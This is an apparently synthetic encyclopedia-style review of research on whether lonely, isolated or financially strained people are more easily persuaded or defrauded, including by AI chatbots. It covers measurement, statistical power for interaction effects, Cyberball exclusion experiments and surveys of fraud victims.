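# Social isolation and susceptibility to persuasion and exploitation by AI

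## What isolation and susceptibility mean, and how a difference is measured

AI systems can hold long, fluent and personal conversations at very little cost, and both persuasion and fraud depend largely on conversation. This raises the question of whether people who are lonely, socially isolated or in economic distress (low income, debt, job loss or a lack of savings) are easier than others to persuade, manipulate or defraud through AI, and whether they are hurt more when it happens.

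A person can use AI against a target, for example by cloning a relative's voice and phoning with an invented emergency, or a chatbot can influence its own user. Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, matter most here. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes examples of both routes and states that the emotional vulnerabilities tied to loneliness "can make individuals more susceptible to manipulation". It cites no study for that statement, and it notes the lack of rigorous long-term research on AI companionship. Writers on AI often treat the claim as too plausible to need a test. It may well be true, but a direct test would have to compare how lonely people and other people respond to the same attempt, which is difficult to do.

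### Loneliness and social isolation

WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) describes loneliness as the painful feeling that comes from a gap between the social connections a person wants and those they have. Social isolation is the objective lack of connections. WHO estimates that one person in six worldwide is lonely, including about 24% of people in low-income countries and 11% in high-income ones. Loneliness and economic distress therefore overlap at the country level.

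Because loneliness is a feeling, researchers measure it by asking people how they feel. The usual short instrument is the three-item UCLA loneliness scale. *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys* (Hughes, Waite and colleagues, 2004) cut it down from a 20-item questionnaire for use in telephone interviews. Respondents report how often they feel that they lack companionship, feel left out, and feel isolated from others. "Hardly ever" scores 1, "some of the time" 2 and "often" 3, so the total runs from 3 to 9. The third item contains the word "isolated" but still measures a feeling. Scores on the short and long scales are closely correlated (.82), and the short scale's internal consistency is .72, which is respectable for three questions.

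Researchers choose the score at which a person counts as "lonely" on this scale. *Urinary incontinence, mental health and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults in Ireland* uses a cutoff of 4, which a person reaches by answering "some of the time" to a single question. *Increased prevalence of loneliness and associated risk factors during the COVID-19 pandemic* uses 5, and *Workplace and non-workplace loneliness* uses 6. Two studies of "lonely people" can therefore describe quite different groups.

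Social isolation is measured by counting a person's social contacts and activities. In *Examining social isolation and loneliness in combination in relation to social support*, Menec, Newall and colleagues (2020) scored about 30,000 Canadians aged 45 to 85 on an index from 0 to 5. A person gets one point for living alone without a partner, one for each of three groups they rarely or never meet (friends or neighbours, relatives, and children), and one for being retired with at most one regular social activity. A person with two or more points counts as isolated. Such an index is rough, since a happily married person with no children or living relatives would count as isolated.

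Isolation and loneliness overlap much less than everyday speech suggests. In the Canadian sample, 74.7% were neither isolated nor lonely, 15.6% were only isolated, 6.7% were only lonely, and 3.0% were both. Fewer than one in six of the isolated people were lonely, and fewer than one in three of the lonely people were isolated. Hughes and colleagues found a similarly weak link in the United States, where no single indicator of isolation, such as marital status or living arrangements, explained more than 5% of the variation in loneliness. The overlap grows in extreme old age. *Prevalence and correlates of loneliness and social isolation in the oldest old* includes one small group of people aged 95 to 107, of whom 29.8% were both isolated and lonely.

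The distinction between loneliness and isolation matters for exploitation because a lonely person may want what a scammer or a chatbot offers, while an isolated person may have nobody around to say that the offer looks wrong. A person can be lonely without being isolated, or isolated without being lonely. *Who Is Next?*, a Japanese study of financial fraud, links victimisation both to a sense of loneliness and to living with family. In the Canadian data, the small group who were both lonely and isolated was also the poorest, with 21.7% having household incomes under 20,000 dollars, compared with 2.1% of people who were neither.

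### Persuasion, manipulation and exploitation

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, divides it by method. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they hold up when the person examines them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a form of manipulation. Coercion is distinct from manipulation because it removes options instead of distorting the choice among them.

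On this account, manipulation is a "process harm", wrong in itself whether or not it works. An "outcome harm" occurs only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change in a way that goes against their own interest. The two need to be measured separately. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues in the model's messages and separately measured changes in what participants believed and did. The number of cues did not reliably predict those changes.

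Exploitation means using a person's need or weakness to gain something at that person's expense. It can be done openly, without manipulation, as when a lender discloses every term of a ruinous loan to someone who cannot pay the rent. Manipulation can also occur without exploitation, as when a health campaign exaggerates a risk to frighten smokers into quitting. The hard cases with lonely users tend to involve both, but a test that checks only for false statements would miss a truthful product that charges more as a user's attachment grows.

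### Four ways a group can come to more harm

Criminologists have a simple account of when crime happens, routine activity theory. A motivated offender meets a suitable target, and no capable guardian is there to stop it. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, apply it to fraud against older people. With the size of the loss added, it gives a breakdown of the harm that a group can expect:

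expected harm = exposure × susceptibility × chance that nobody intervenes × size of loss

Exposure is how often a person meets an attempt to persuade or exploit them. Susceptibility is the chance that an attempt succeeds once the person meets it. The third factor covers anyone or anything that might stop the harm after the person has been taken in, such as relatives, bank staff or software filters. Some invented figures show how the factors combine.

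| Group (invented figures) | Attempts a year | Susceptibility | Nobody intervenes | Loss | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 10 | 2% | 50% | $1,000 | $100 |
| Each factor 1.5 times higher | 15 | 3% | 75% | $1,500 | $506 |
| Only exposure higher | 20 | 2% | 50% | $1,000 | $200 |

In the second row, each of the four factors is only 1.5 times as high as in the comparison group, yet the group suffers about five times the harm, because the factors multiply to 5.06. A laboratory experiment would find no difference between the group in the last row and the comparison group, although the former group suffers twice the harm. The experiment gives every participant the same attempt, so it holds exposure constant and measures only susceptibility. A difference in exposure alone is a real possibility with companion chatbots, since lonely people may just spend more hours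 talking to them.

A survey of victims, by contrast, records the combined result of several factors and cannot easily separate them. DeLiema and colleagues report that loneliness was associated with more frequent victimisation, but the reason could be that lonely people faced more attempts, that a larger share of those attempts succeeded, or that other people stepped in less often to stop them.

Findings also depend on how victimization is measured. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents*, used the same survey of known victims to compare the incidents people reported with those US postal inspectors had recorded. Loneliness was associated with the reported incidents, and low social engagement with the recorded ones.

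The formula multiplies group averages, so it gives too low a figure if the people who meet the most attempts are also the most susceptible. Dollars are also a poor measure of harm. DeLiema and colleagues class people as financially fragile if they probably or certainly could not find $2,000 for an unexpected need in the next month. Someone in that position may miss rent after losing $1,000.

### Measuring a difference in susceptibility

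Suppose researchers assign people at random to a persuasive attempt (T = 1) or to a control condition (T = 0), having first recorded who is lonely (L = 1) and who is not (L = 0). The outcome Y is the percentage who agree to put savings into a dubious fund. The standard model is

Y = b0 + b1·T + b2·L + b3·T×L

Among people who are not lonely, the average is b0 without the attempt and b0 + b1 with it, so the attempt adds b1. Among lonely people, the average is b0 + b2 without the attempt and b0 + b1 + b2 + b3 with it, so the attempt adds b1 + b3. The two effects differ by b3. Statisticians call such a difference moderation, and b3 the interaction term.

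The difference in susceptibility is b3, the extra effect the attempt has on lonely people, while b2 is the gap between the groups without the attempt. Suppose 10% of people who are not lonely invest without the attempt and 20% with it, while for lonely people the figures are 18% and 28%. The attempt adds ten points in both groups, so b3 is zero, and b2 is the eight-point gap that was already there. Someone who compared only people exposed to the attempt would see lonely people investing more often, 28% against 20%, and might wrongly conclude that they are easier to persuade. If the lonely group had gone from 18% to 33% instead, b3 would be five points, and the claim that lonely people are more susceptible would have some support.

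The measured difference also depends on the scale. If a rate rises from 10% to 20% in one group and from 20% to 40% in the other, it doubles in both, but b3 is ten percentage points. Percentage points are the right unit for counting extra victims.

Estimating b3 takes far more people than estimating the average effect of the attempt. The statistician Andrew Gelman set out the arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). Take N people, half of them treated and half of them lonely, and let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome within each group. The average effect compares two halves of the sample, so its standard error is

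√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction is a difference between two differences. It draws on four quarters of the sample, and its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

which is twice as large. Now suppose that the interaction is half the size of the average effect, as when an attempt moves one group by 25 points and the other by 15. Half the signal with twice the noise leaves a ratio one quarter as good. Precision improves only with the square root of the sample, so making up a factor of four takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

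A study with the conventional 80% chance of detecting the average effect has about a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction. Estimates of the interaction that reach statistical significance are, on average, more than three times too large. If an ordinary persuasion experiment finds no difference for lonely people, that is therefore weak evidence that none exists, and a striking difference in a modest sample deserves suspicion. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives the sample needed to detect an interaction as 664 participants for one of 0.6 standard deviations and 10,624 for one of 0.15.

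The multiple of 16 is a default, and it changes with the sizes of the effects in the two groups. Gelman works through other cases in a 2023 follow-up post. If the effects are 10 and 30 points, the multiple falls to 4. If the attempt has no effect on one group and moves the other by 40 points, detecting the interaction takes no more people than detecting the average effect. So if loneliness made an enormous difference to susceptibility, studies of ordinary size could detect it.

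The multiple of 16 assumes that half the sample is lonely, but in the Canadian data about one person in ten was. With that proportion, the same formula gives a multiple of about 44, unless researchers deliberately recruit extra lonely people. Error in the loneliness score weakens the estimate further, which also raises the multiple. Studies also have to measure loneliness. Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 participants across nine studies, which might be enough to start looking for a difference, but their closing questionnaire covered impressions of the model, AI literacy and trust in AI, not loneliness.

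### Two confounds

Outside the laboratory, a link between loneliness and being defrauded can arise without loneliness making anyone more susceptible.

Being defrauded can make people lonely, so a link between loneliness and fraud may reflect reverse causation. *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization* (Bai, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of what happens to victims afterwards and found depression, shame, social withdrawal, strained family relationships and a loss of trust in others. A survey that measures loneliness and past fraud on the same day cannot show which came first, and most research on vulnerability to fraud has this cross-sectional design, as *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes. To establish the order of events, that study took a measure of perceived financial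 vulnerability from 2018, looked at frauds reported in 2022, and excluded anyone whose fraud dated from before 2018. This left 304 people, of whom 19 had been defrauded. Samples shrink like this whenever researchers follow a fairly rare event forward in time.

Isolation and victimization can also be correlated because something else causes both, even when the isolation came first. Depression is the obvious candidate. *The Association of Social Support and Loneliness with Symptoms of Depression* pools pandemic-era studies and reports a correlation of about .49 between depressive symptoms and loneliness, and Leguizamon and colleagues cite earlier work in which depressive symptoms predicted later fraud victimization. Bereavement makes people lonely and may also leave them with an inheritance to invest and no partner to consult. *The role of social-psychological factors of victimity on victimization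 of online fraud* suggests that divorce and unemployment can reduce a person's social support while creating a need for new friends, a job or a loan. Each of those needs brings contact with people who exploit it. Cognitive decline can both reduce social contact and impair financial judgement, but the victim survey by DeLiema and colleagues did not measure cognition, so it cannot rule out this explanation.

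Statistical adjustment helps only in part. A study should control for depression if it causes loneliness. But if loneliness causes depression, and depression makes people more susceptible, controlling for it removes part of the effect under study. Menec and colleagues note that the influence runs both ways, so the estimate can be biased whether or not a study controls for depression.

Experiments have the same problem, because they randomly assign the persuasive attempt and not the loneliness. A well-estimated b3 would show that lonely people respond more strongly, which is enough for deciding whom to protect. It would not show whether relieving their loneliness would make them safer, since depressed or bereaved people might account for the whole difference. Psychologists cannot assign participants to years of loneliness, but they can randomly assign them to a few minutes of social exclusion,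 in which other people ignore or reject them.

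## Theory and laboratory experiments on social exclusion

Experiments that randomly assign participants to be left out by other players avoid both confounds, because the excluded participants are no more likely than the rest to be depressed, bereaved or already defrauded. However, findings about a few minutes of exclusion may not carry over to loneliness, and theorists disagree about whether exclusion should make people more or less susceptible.

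### Why exclusion might make people compliant, suspicious or merely unprotected

In a 1995 paper, Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary described the desire for attachments to other people as a fundamental human motivation. If they are right, someone who has just lost acceptance should look for it elsewhere, and agreeing with people is an easy way to get it. The psychologist Kipling Williams developed this idea into a three-stage model, which Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues summarise in *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (2015). In this model, ostracism (the usual term for social exclusion in this literature) hurts immediately and threatens four needs: belonging, self-esteem, control and a sense that one's existence matters. The person then reflects on what happened and tries to restore whichever needs were harmed. If the exclusion lasts for months or years and these attempts fail, the person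 becomes helpless, alienated and depressed.

Compliance occurs in the middle of this sequence, when people are trying to make themselves acceptable again. Carter-Sowell, Chen and Williams (2008), in *Ostracism increases social susceptibility*, feared that this makes them "easy prey for compliance professionals" such as telemarketers, and possibly for con artists and cult recruiters. But the model also allows for hostility, since aggression can help a person regain control or get noticed. Because the model accommodates both reactions, observing either one gives it only modest support, and experiments that show when each occurs are more useful.

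John Cacioppo and Louise Hawkley's theory concerns lasting loneliness rather than a single rejection. They argue that people who feel isolated also feel unsafe, because for most of human history someone without a group was in real danger. Lonely people therefore become more alert to signs of social threat, largely without noticing. They expect coldness, read it into ambiguous behaviour, remember it better and hold back. Other people then keep their distance, which confirms the expectation. The theory implies that a lonely person should distrust a friendly stranger who offers an investment tip.

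That distrust seems unlikely to protect anyone from fraud. On this account, lonely people watch mainly for rejection, not deceit, and neither a romance scammer who answers every message warmly nor a companion chatbot gives any sign of rejecting them. De Gennaro, Krumhuber and Lucas (2020), in *Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion*, cite evidence that people who fear judgement are more comfortable with a virtual agent than with a person. A lonely person could therefore be guarded with neighbours and bank clerks but open with a chatbot, which would leave them especially exposed to exploitation.

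Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson introduced routine activity theory in 1979 to explain crime patterns in the United States. Its early applications were to property crime and sexual assault, where a capable guardian against the crime might be a witness, a lock or an alarm. For fraud, DeLiema and colleagues count friends and relatives who can look over a financial decision as guardians, and they treat loneliness separately, as something that makes a person a more suitable target. On this theory, an isolated person can be just as sceptical as everyone else and still lose more, because nobody asks about the transfer when a lie does succeed. Scammers also remove existing guardians by persuading victims to keep the relationship secret and to lie to bank staff about what a payment is for.

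### The Cyberball game

Psychologists used to study exclusion with actors, who tossed a real ball to the participant a few times and then only to each other. This was inefficient and the actors needed training, so Williams, Christopher Cheung and Wilma Choi replaced them with a computer program in 2000, according to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's guide to running the experiment, *Ostracism*.

In the resulting game, Cyberball, the participant sees three figures throwing a ball on a screen and believes that other people control two of them, though the program controls both. The experimenter says the game is only a warm-up for the imagination and asks the participant to picture the other players, the place and the weather, so that nobody treats it as a test they could fail. A typical game has 30 throws and takes about five minutes. Included participants receive about a third of the throws,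 while excluded participants get the ball a couple of times at the start and never again. Nobody tells excluded participants that they are being left out or why.

Exclusion in the game reliably makes people feel bad. Hartgerink and colleagues pooled 120 Cyberball experiments with 11,869 participants. On the first measure, usually a questionnaire about mood or needs, excluded participants did worse than included ones by 1.36 standard deviations, a very large effect for psychology. On the last measure, taken on average just under five minutes after the game, the difference had fallen to about 0.75 standard deviations. The results varied greatly between experiments, even those with nearly identical set-ups.

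### What excluded people agree to

Williams, Cheung and Choi followed the game with a test of conformity. They ran the study online on the pretext of comparing the perceptual abilities of PC and Mac users, which let them vary whether the other players seemed to belong to the participant's own group. After the game, each participant joined a new group of six, and a rigged spinning wheel ensured that the participant always answered last. Participants saw a simple shape for five seconds, then had to pick which of six complex figures contained it. On three of the six trials, the other five members, all simulated, chose the same wrong figure. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel report that excluded participants went along with the wrong answer more often than included participants.

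That supports the need to belong as an explanation, although one result fits it poorly. Participants who had played with users of their own kind of computer reported about the same sense of belonging whether or not the others had excluded them, yet the excluded ones still conformed more. If people conform to repair a damaged sense of belonging, the excluded participants should have reported less of it. Another explanation is that exclusion may impair concentration, and a distracted person who cannot find the shape has good reason to copy five others. *It is More than Thought that Counts*, a study of exclusion and aggression, cites work in which rejection reduced intelligent thought. The control participants who did the perception task alone had not played Cyberball, so the experiment did not measure how well excluded people see the shapes without a group to copy.

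A request for money avoids this problem because it has no correct answer. Carter-Sowell and colleagues randomly assigned 65 Purdue University undergraduates to be included or excluded in Cyberball. Each participant then sat in a waiting room with an actor in a marching-band T-shirt, who asked them to pledge money to the band. The experimenters said the actor had not been in the game. Some participants received only this request. Others first answered a few easy questions (the foot-in-the-door technique) or first turned down a request for $100 (door-in-the-face). Salespeople use both techniques to make the real request harder to refuse.

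Excluded students pledged more money than included students (F(1, 59) = 6.50, p = .013). Exclusion accounted for 9.7% of the variation in pledges, equivalent to a difference of roughly 0.66 standard deviations between the groups. In the excluded group, 58% pledged something, compared with 32% in the included group, but this difference was not statistically significant. Hardly anyone pledges money to a marching band without being asked, so the gap between the groups without a request (b2 in the regression model) is close to zero. The gap after the request is therefore a difference in susceptibility, and exclusion was randomly assigned. Of the experiments on exclusion and compliance, this one comes closest to the question about fraud.

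The experiment is better evidence about generosity than about manipulation, however. Neither sales tactic raised pledges above those from a plain request, and exclusion had no detectable effect on how well the tactics worked. The excluded students gave more when simply asked. With about eleven people in each of the six combinations of game and request, the experiment could have detected only a huge increase in susceptibility to sales tactics. Exclusion also affected behaviour much less than feelings. It raised students' scores for threatened needs by 3.04 standard deviations and lowered their mood by 1.50.

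Riva, Williams and colleagues (2014) studied responses to orders rather than requests in *Orders to Shoot (a camera)*. They assigned 62 people to exclusion, inclusion or a control condition. An experimenter then told each of them to go outside, at temperatures below 30°F (about −1°C), and take 39 creative photographs. Excluded participants were more likely to obey the instruction to be creative. Included and control participants did not differ, which suggests that exclusion raises obedience rather than that inclusion lowers it. But with only about 20 people per condition, the study could easily have missed a real difference between those two groups.

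Conformity, donations and obedience all changed in the direction that the need to belong predicts. If exclusion had made people suspicious, they would have given less to the stranger in the waiting room, but they gave more. Still, the donation and obedience samples were small, Williams was involved in all three experiments, and participants agreed only to harmless things.

Hartgerink and colleagues' large meta-analysis does not make up for this. Only 14 of the first measures and 14 of the last were about responses towards other people, so the analysis pooled helpful acts, such as donations, with hostile ones, such as blasts of noise or doses of hot sauce. It found that exclusion affects these responses less than it affects feelings, but an average of helpful and hostile acts cannot show whether people become more obliging. Even for the donation experiment, the analysis seems to include only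 questionnaire results, because the two effect sizes listed, 2.86 and 1.48, are far too large to be the difference in pledges and are close to the experiment's results for needs and mood.

### When exclusion does not produce compliance

*Ostracism Online* (Wolf, Levordashka and colleagues, including Williams, 2015) compared Cyberball with an imitation social network that excludes people by giving their profiles few "likes". The two methods had similar effects on needs and mood, and neither made participants conform more. The paper offers the plausible explanation that participants had to decide whether to agree with the people who had just excluded them. In the 2000 experiment, participants responded to a new group.

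*Emotional reactions to deviance in groups* supports a similar interpretation. People who held a minority opinion felt more rejected, and conformed more, when more group members responded angrily. But feeling rejected was associated with less conformity, so something else about the anger must have made them conform. The proposed explanation is that people conform when they want the group to accept them again and conforming could achieve this. *The Echoes of Ostracism and Peer Opinion in Subjective Tasks* (Hall, Buck and Diel, 2025) likewise found that exclusion on social media encouraged conformity on matters of opinion only under certain conditions, and that conformity depended on how important the task was.

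A narrower version of the theory fits these results better than the original. In this version, excluded people comply with someone who offers a realistic chance of acceptance, not with just anyone. They would still be susceptible to romance scammers and companion chatbots, because both are new to the person, had no part in any earlier rejection, and are practically guaranteed to offer acceptance.

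Studies also link exclusion to aggression and withdrawal. *It is More than Thought that Counts* lists reduced helpfulness among the consequences of exclusion, along with greater conformity, compliance and obedience. It also distinguishes ostracism, which is passive and often ambiguous, from open rejection, and attributes part of the disagreement between studies to that difference. *Cyber-ostracism and academic engagement among Chinese university students* cites one study in which online exclusion predicted aggression among undergraduates and another that linked ostracism to social withdrawal among adolescents, partly through lower self-esteem. Unlike the laboratory results, these are associations, and aggressive or withdrawn students may be excluded because of how they behave. If exclusion does lead to withdrawal, it could lower the risk of fraud, because the person meets fewer people who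 might cheat them in person, but also raise it, because they have fewer friends to notice a suspicious payment.

*The visual influence of ostracism* provides some support for the idea that exclusion sharpens attention to threat. After a game of Cyberball, participants did a binocular rivalry task, in which each eye sees a different picture and awareness switches between the two. The pictures were houses and the faces of the other players. The faces of players who had excluded the participant dominated awareness longest. This is what Cacioppo and Hawkley would expect, but the extra attention went to people who had already harmed the participant. A scammer or a new chatbot has no such history, and being aware of a face for longer doesn't show that someone would refuse a request.

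Exclusion might also lead people to lose money without making them easier to persuade. In the first of two experiments described by PsyPost, Melissa Buelow and James Wirth had 83 people play a virtual ball-toss game. They found that people made riskier decisions after being excluded. An excluded person could accept a bad investment because the gamble appeals to them, rather than to please the seller. None of the three theories directly predicts this, and an experiment that only counted who invested could not distinguish it from compliance.

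### Seeing human qualities in machines

A chatbot can presumably satisfy a wish for acceptance only if the user treats it as something that can accept them. In *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction*, Epley, Akalis and colleagues (2008) proposed that people who lack human company compensate by anthropomorphizing, or attributing human qualities to nonhuman things. Cacioppo, who co-wrote the paper, also supported the idea that lonely people are wary of other humans. Three studies supported the paper's proposal. Chronically lonely people saw more human qualities in gadgets, and making participants feel lonely increased their tendency to see such qualities in animals or to believe in religious agents such as God. Other negative moods did not seem to explain the results.

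The finding for chronic loneliness has since failed to replicate. *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues, 2024) repeated the correlational part with 885 people in the United States and found weak or no support for the link. The study was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before data collection and the result could not affect whether it was published. Participants did attribute more human qualities to gadgets they felt less able to control.

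Chambers's (2024) editorial assessment of the replication, *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, calls it a non-replication and adds that later attempts to induce loneliness experimentally had produced mixed results. A reviewer's main concern was that participants gave the objects low scores for human qualities. If nearly everyone scores an alarm clock low, there is little variation for loneliness to explain. This matters for chatbots because a program that converses fluently encourages people to attribute human qualities to it more than a clock does. The replication weakens the general claim that lonely people are more likely to anthropomorphize machines, but it did not test this with machines that talk.

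Loneliness may also be the wrong trait to measure. In 2016, Jennifer Bartz, Kristina Tchalova and Can Fenerci replicated the link between loneliness and anthropomorphism, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*. But attachment anxiety, a persistent worry about whether other people care, predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. Thinking about someone close reduced anthropomorphism. If attachment anxiety is also the better predictor with chatbots, the most responsive users could include people with partners and plenty of friends, and a screening question about loneliness would miss them.

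Anthropomorphism is a problem only if it gives the machine more influence. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial with the companion chatbot Replika, hypothesizes that people who want connection see the chatbot as more human, and that seeing it as human increases its social effect on them.

De Gennaro and colleagues tested whether talking to a chatbot could improve people's mood after social exclusion. They recruited 133 people and, because of technical problems, had usable data from 128, whose average age was 24. Each participant wrote a profile for an imitation social network. Every participant's profile received one "like", while the other profiles received four on average. Half of the participants then talked about the experience with Rose, an animated character with a synthetic voice, who offered sympathy. The other half answered questions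 on a form that only thanked them for their feedback. Those who talked to Rose reported a better mood afterwards than those who filled in the form.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of sympathy, because Rose also had a face, a voice and some small talk that the form lacked. It does show that a crude machine can comfort someone after a rejection. Participants mostly chose their replies from menus, so the exchange was very different from a conversation with a current chatbot. The script also encouraged anthropomorphism by having Rose tell participants that it "feels so much better to be seen as a living being".

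De Gennaro and colleagues wanted to help excluded people, and their chatbot, Rose, asked for nothing in return. Everyone who talked to Rose had first been excluded, so the study cannot show whether exclusion made participants more responsive. An experiment on exploitation could combine this design with that of Carter-Sowell and colleagues, in which a human made the requests. Researchers would exclude half of the participants, then have a chatbot talk to everyone and ask for a donation or recommend a purchase. A sample of 128 would give about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, which is somewhat smaller than the effect Carter-Sowell and colleagues found. Testing whether exclusion matters more when a machine asks would require adding a human who makes the same request, and a far larger sample because the test is of an interaction.

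### From five minutes of exclusion to years of loneliness

The experiments support a fairly narrow claim, that people whom a group has just excluded are more willing to do small things for a newcomer. Extending this claim to lonely people in general requires several assumptions, and the weakest is that long-term exclusion affects people in the same way as brief exclusion. In Williams's model, long-term exclusion ends in resignation, and a person who has given up on acceptance may no longer try to please others. Hartgerink and colleagues consider this stage both impossible and unethical to study in the laboratory. Büttner, Jauch and colleagues, in *It will (never) stop hurting*, ask whether repeatedly excluded people become more sensitive to exclusion or go numb. Cyberball overstates how strongly a lonely person reacts to another snub if they go numb, and understates it if they become more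 sensitive. The failed replication on gadgets is another reason for caution, because it found little sign in chronically lonely people of an effect that researchers had reported after briefly inducing loneliness.

The laboratory effect is also short-lived. Hartgerink and colleagues mention studies in which participants recovered fully within five to ten minutes, although socially anxious people were still recovering after 45 minutes. In the donation experiment, the request came almost immediately after the game. A scammer who phones at a random time will rarely reach someone in the few minutes after an exclusion, but a companion chatbot is always available, and people may well turn to it just after an argument or a rejection. The experiments therefore model these chatbot conversations better than they model cold calls, even for users who are not generally lonely.

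Participants in the Cyberball studies were about 20 years old on average, and no sample had an average age above 32.5. Hartgerink and colleagues found no effect of age within that range, but this is little evidence about pensioners. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel mention research in which exclusion hurt older adults less than younger ones. If so, a retired widow might react less to a snub than these younger participants did, and her risk of being defrauded would have to come from something else, such as having nobody to consult.

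The experiments could not have detected the risk of lacking a guardian, because every student sat alone in the waiting room with the person asking for money, whether they had been included or excluded in the game. The results therefore neither support nor weaken routine activity theory. An experiment could test the theory by letting half of the participants consult a friend before they answer, but the friend would have to be someone the participant had not been persuaded to deceive.

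## Surveys and cohort studies of fraud victims

Researchers can use surveys of real victims to look for the protection that friends and relatives provide, because these surveys record who lives alone and who has regular company. However, both confounds apply again, because loneliness was not randomly assigned. The survey of known victims by DeLiema and colleagues is the best place to start, because it measured loneliness and social contact separately in the same people.

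### Loneliness, contact and repeated mail fraud

US postal inspectors intercept letters sent to addresses where fraud operations collect payments, and return the money to the senders. DeLiema and colleagues used the return addresses to list households in which somebody had answered a scam. The first batch contained 16,903 usable addresses from 2,857 households, an average of nearly six intercepted letters per household in about a year and a half. A second batch brought the list to 4,081 households. The researchers wrote to all of them, with a two-dollar bill showing through the envelope window, and 23% replied. After excluding people under 60 and incomplete questionnaires, they had 823 respondents, with an average age of nearly 78.

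Respondents reported how often in the past year they had paid money in response to five kinds of scam: prizes and grants, products and services, investments, charities, and people posing as a relative, friend or romantic partner. The average was 7.6 incidents. A regression estimated how the number of incidents varied with each characteristic, holding the others constant.

| Characteristic | Difference in incidents | 95% confidence interval |
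|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, per point on a scale from 1 to 3 | 46% more | 28% to 67% more |
| Living with others | 2% more | 18% fewer to 26% more |
| Contact with friends and family, per point on a scale from 1 to 4 | 6% fewer | 15% fewer to 3% more |
| Asking trusted people about financial decisions, per point on a scale from 1 to 4 | 10% more | 2% fewer to 23% more |

Only the result for loneliness is statistically significant. The loneliness scale spans two points, so someone who often feels lonely on all three questions would report about twice as many incidents (1.46² = 2.13) as someone who hardly ever does. Taken at face value, the table suggests that lonely people are at higher risk even if they have a spouse and a busy family, and that being widowed or having few visitors adds no special risk for people who are content. This pattern is more consistent with victims wanting something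 the scammer offers than with their having nobody to stop them.

The finding about contact is weaker than it looks, though. The confidence interval includes a reduction in incidents of up to 39% over the three steps on the scale from almost no contact to daily contact. The regression also holds loneliness constant, so if seeing friends protects people by making them less lonely, the estimate for contact leaves that benefit out. Loneliness was associated with the frauds that people reported, whereas low social engagement was associated with those in the inspectors' records. More than a third of the respondents reported no fraud, although somebody at their address had paid a scammer. Lonely people may simply remember or admit more of the fraud they experience.

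Contact is also only a rough measure of guardianship, because a man can phone his daughter every day and never mention a sweepstakes scam, especially if the scammer has told him to keep it secret. DeLiema and colleagues add that people sometimes hear about fraudulent schemes, such as Ponzi schemes, from friends they trust.

Every household in the sample had already paid a scammer, so the survey can show who pays repeatedly but not who pays for the first time. Including only victims can also distort the comparison between lonely people and others. Suppose that either loneliness or a failing memory is enough to make someone answer a mail scam. Victims who are not lonely will then mostly have failing memories, and if a failing memory leads to repeated fraud, loneliness will look less harmful than it is. Fraud can also make its victims lonely, and this reverse causation makes loneliness look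 more harmful than it is. The data cannot show which error is larger. The researchers also had no names, so the person who filled in the questionnaire may not be the one who paid.

The survey's regression partly separates exposure from susceptibility. It adjusted for four habits that bring people into contact with scammers, such as answering calls from unknown numbers and entering sweepstakes, and loneliness still predicted more incidents. But the four questions had an internal consistency of only .39, so the adjustment probably missed a good deal of exposure. Weissberger (2024), in *Age Modifies the Interactive Effect of Loneliness and Social Support*, cites evidence for both explanations. In one study of fraud victims, lonelier people had more weekly contact with telemarketers and had lost more money. In another study, susceptibility to persuasion statistically accounted for part of the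 link between loneliness and vulnerability to fraud.

Few surveys measure these stages separately. *Who's at Risk and Why?* (Hu, Andrade and Chen, 2025) does, using separate outcomes for exposure to fraud, the type of victimization and the amount lost among 8,151 Chinese participants aged 57 and over. Earlier experience of fraud was linked to all three, which matches the many repeat payers in the American mail data. Researchers should therefore ask survey participants about earlier frauds before attributing a new one to loneliness.

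### Living alone and living with family

*Extended editorial*, a 2025 overview of fraud in ageing societies, lists loneliness and living alone as a single risk factor. Two Japanese studies show why loneliness and living alone should be considered separately, but their findings on living arrangements conflict.

*Who Is Next?* used an online survey of 11,218 adults with an average age of 48. In the previous three years, 558 of them had experienced fictitious billing, loan guarantee or refund fraud. People who lived with family had about twice the odds of reporting one of these frauds, after adjustment for age, income, marital status and other characteristics. The odds were 22% higher for each step up a five-point loneliness scale.

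The result for families may arise because the survey counted people as victims even if they had experienced a fraud but lost nothing. If a husband tells his wife to hang up on a fraudster, he has acted as a capable guardian, but the survey still counts her as a victim. A larger household might also receive more calls and invoices. The study therefore doesn't show that relatives make people more likely to lose money.

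*Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* (Ueno, Arakawa and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite. The study compared 56 victims who had gone to the police in Kyoto Prefecture with 99 people who had never been victims, all aged 60 or over. Nearly half of the victims lived alone, while the others most often lived as couples. Only 46% of the victims went out every day, compared with 74% of the others. When the researchers put all the characteristics into one regression, going out less often still predicted victimization, but living alone did not.

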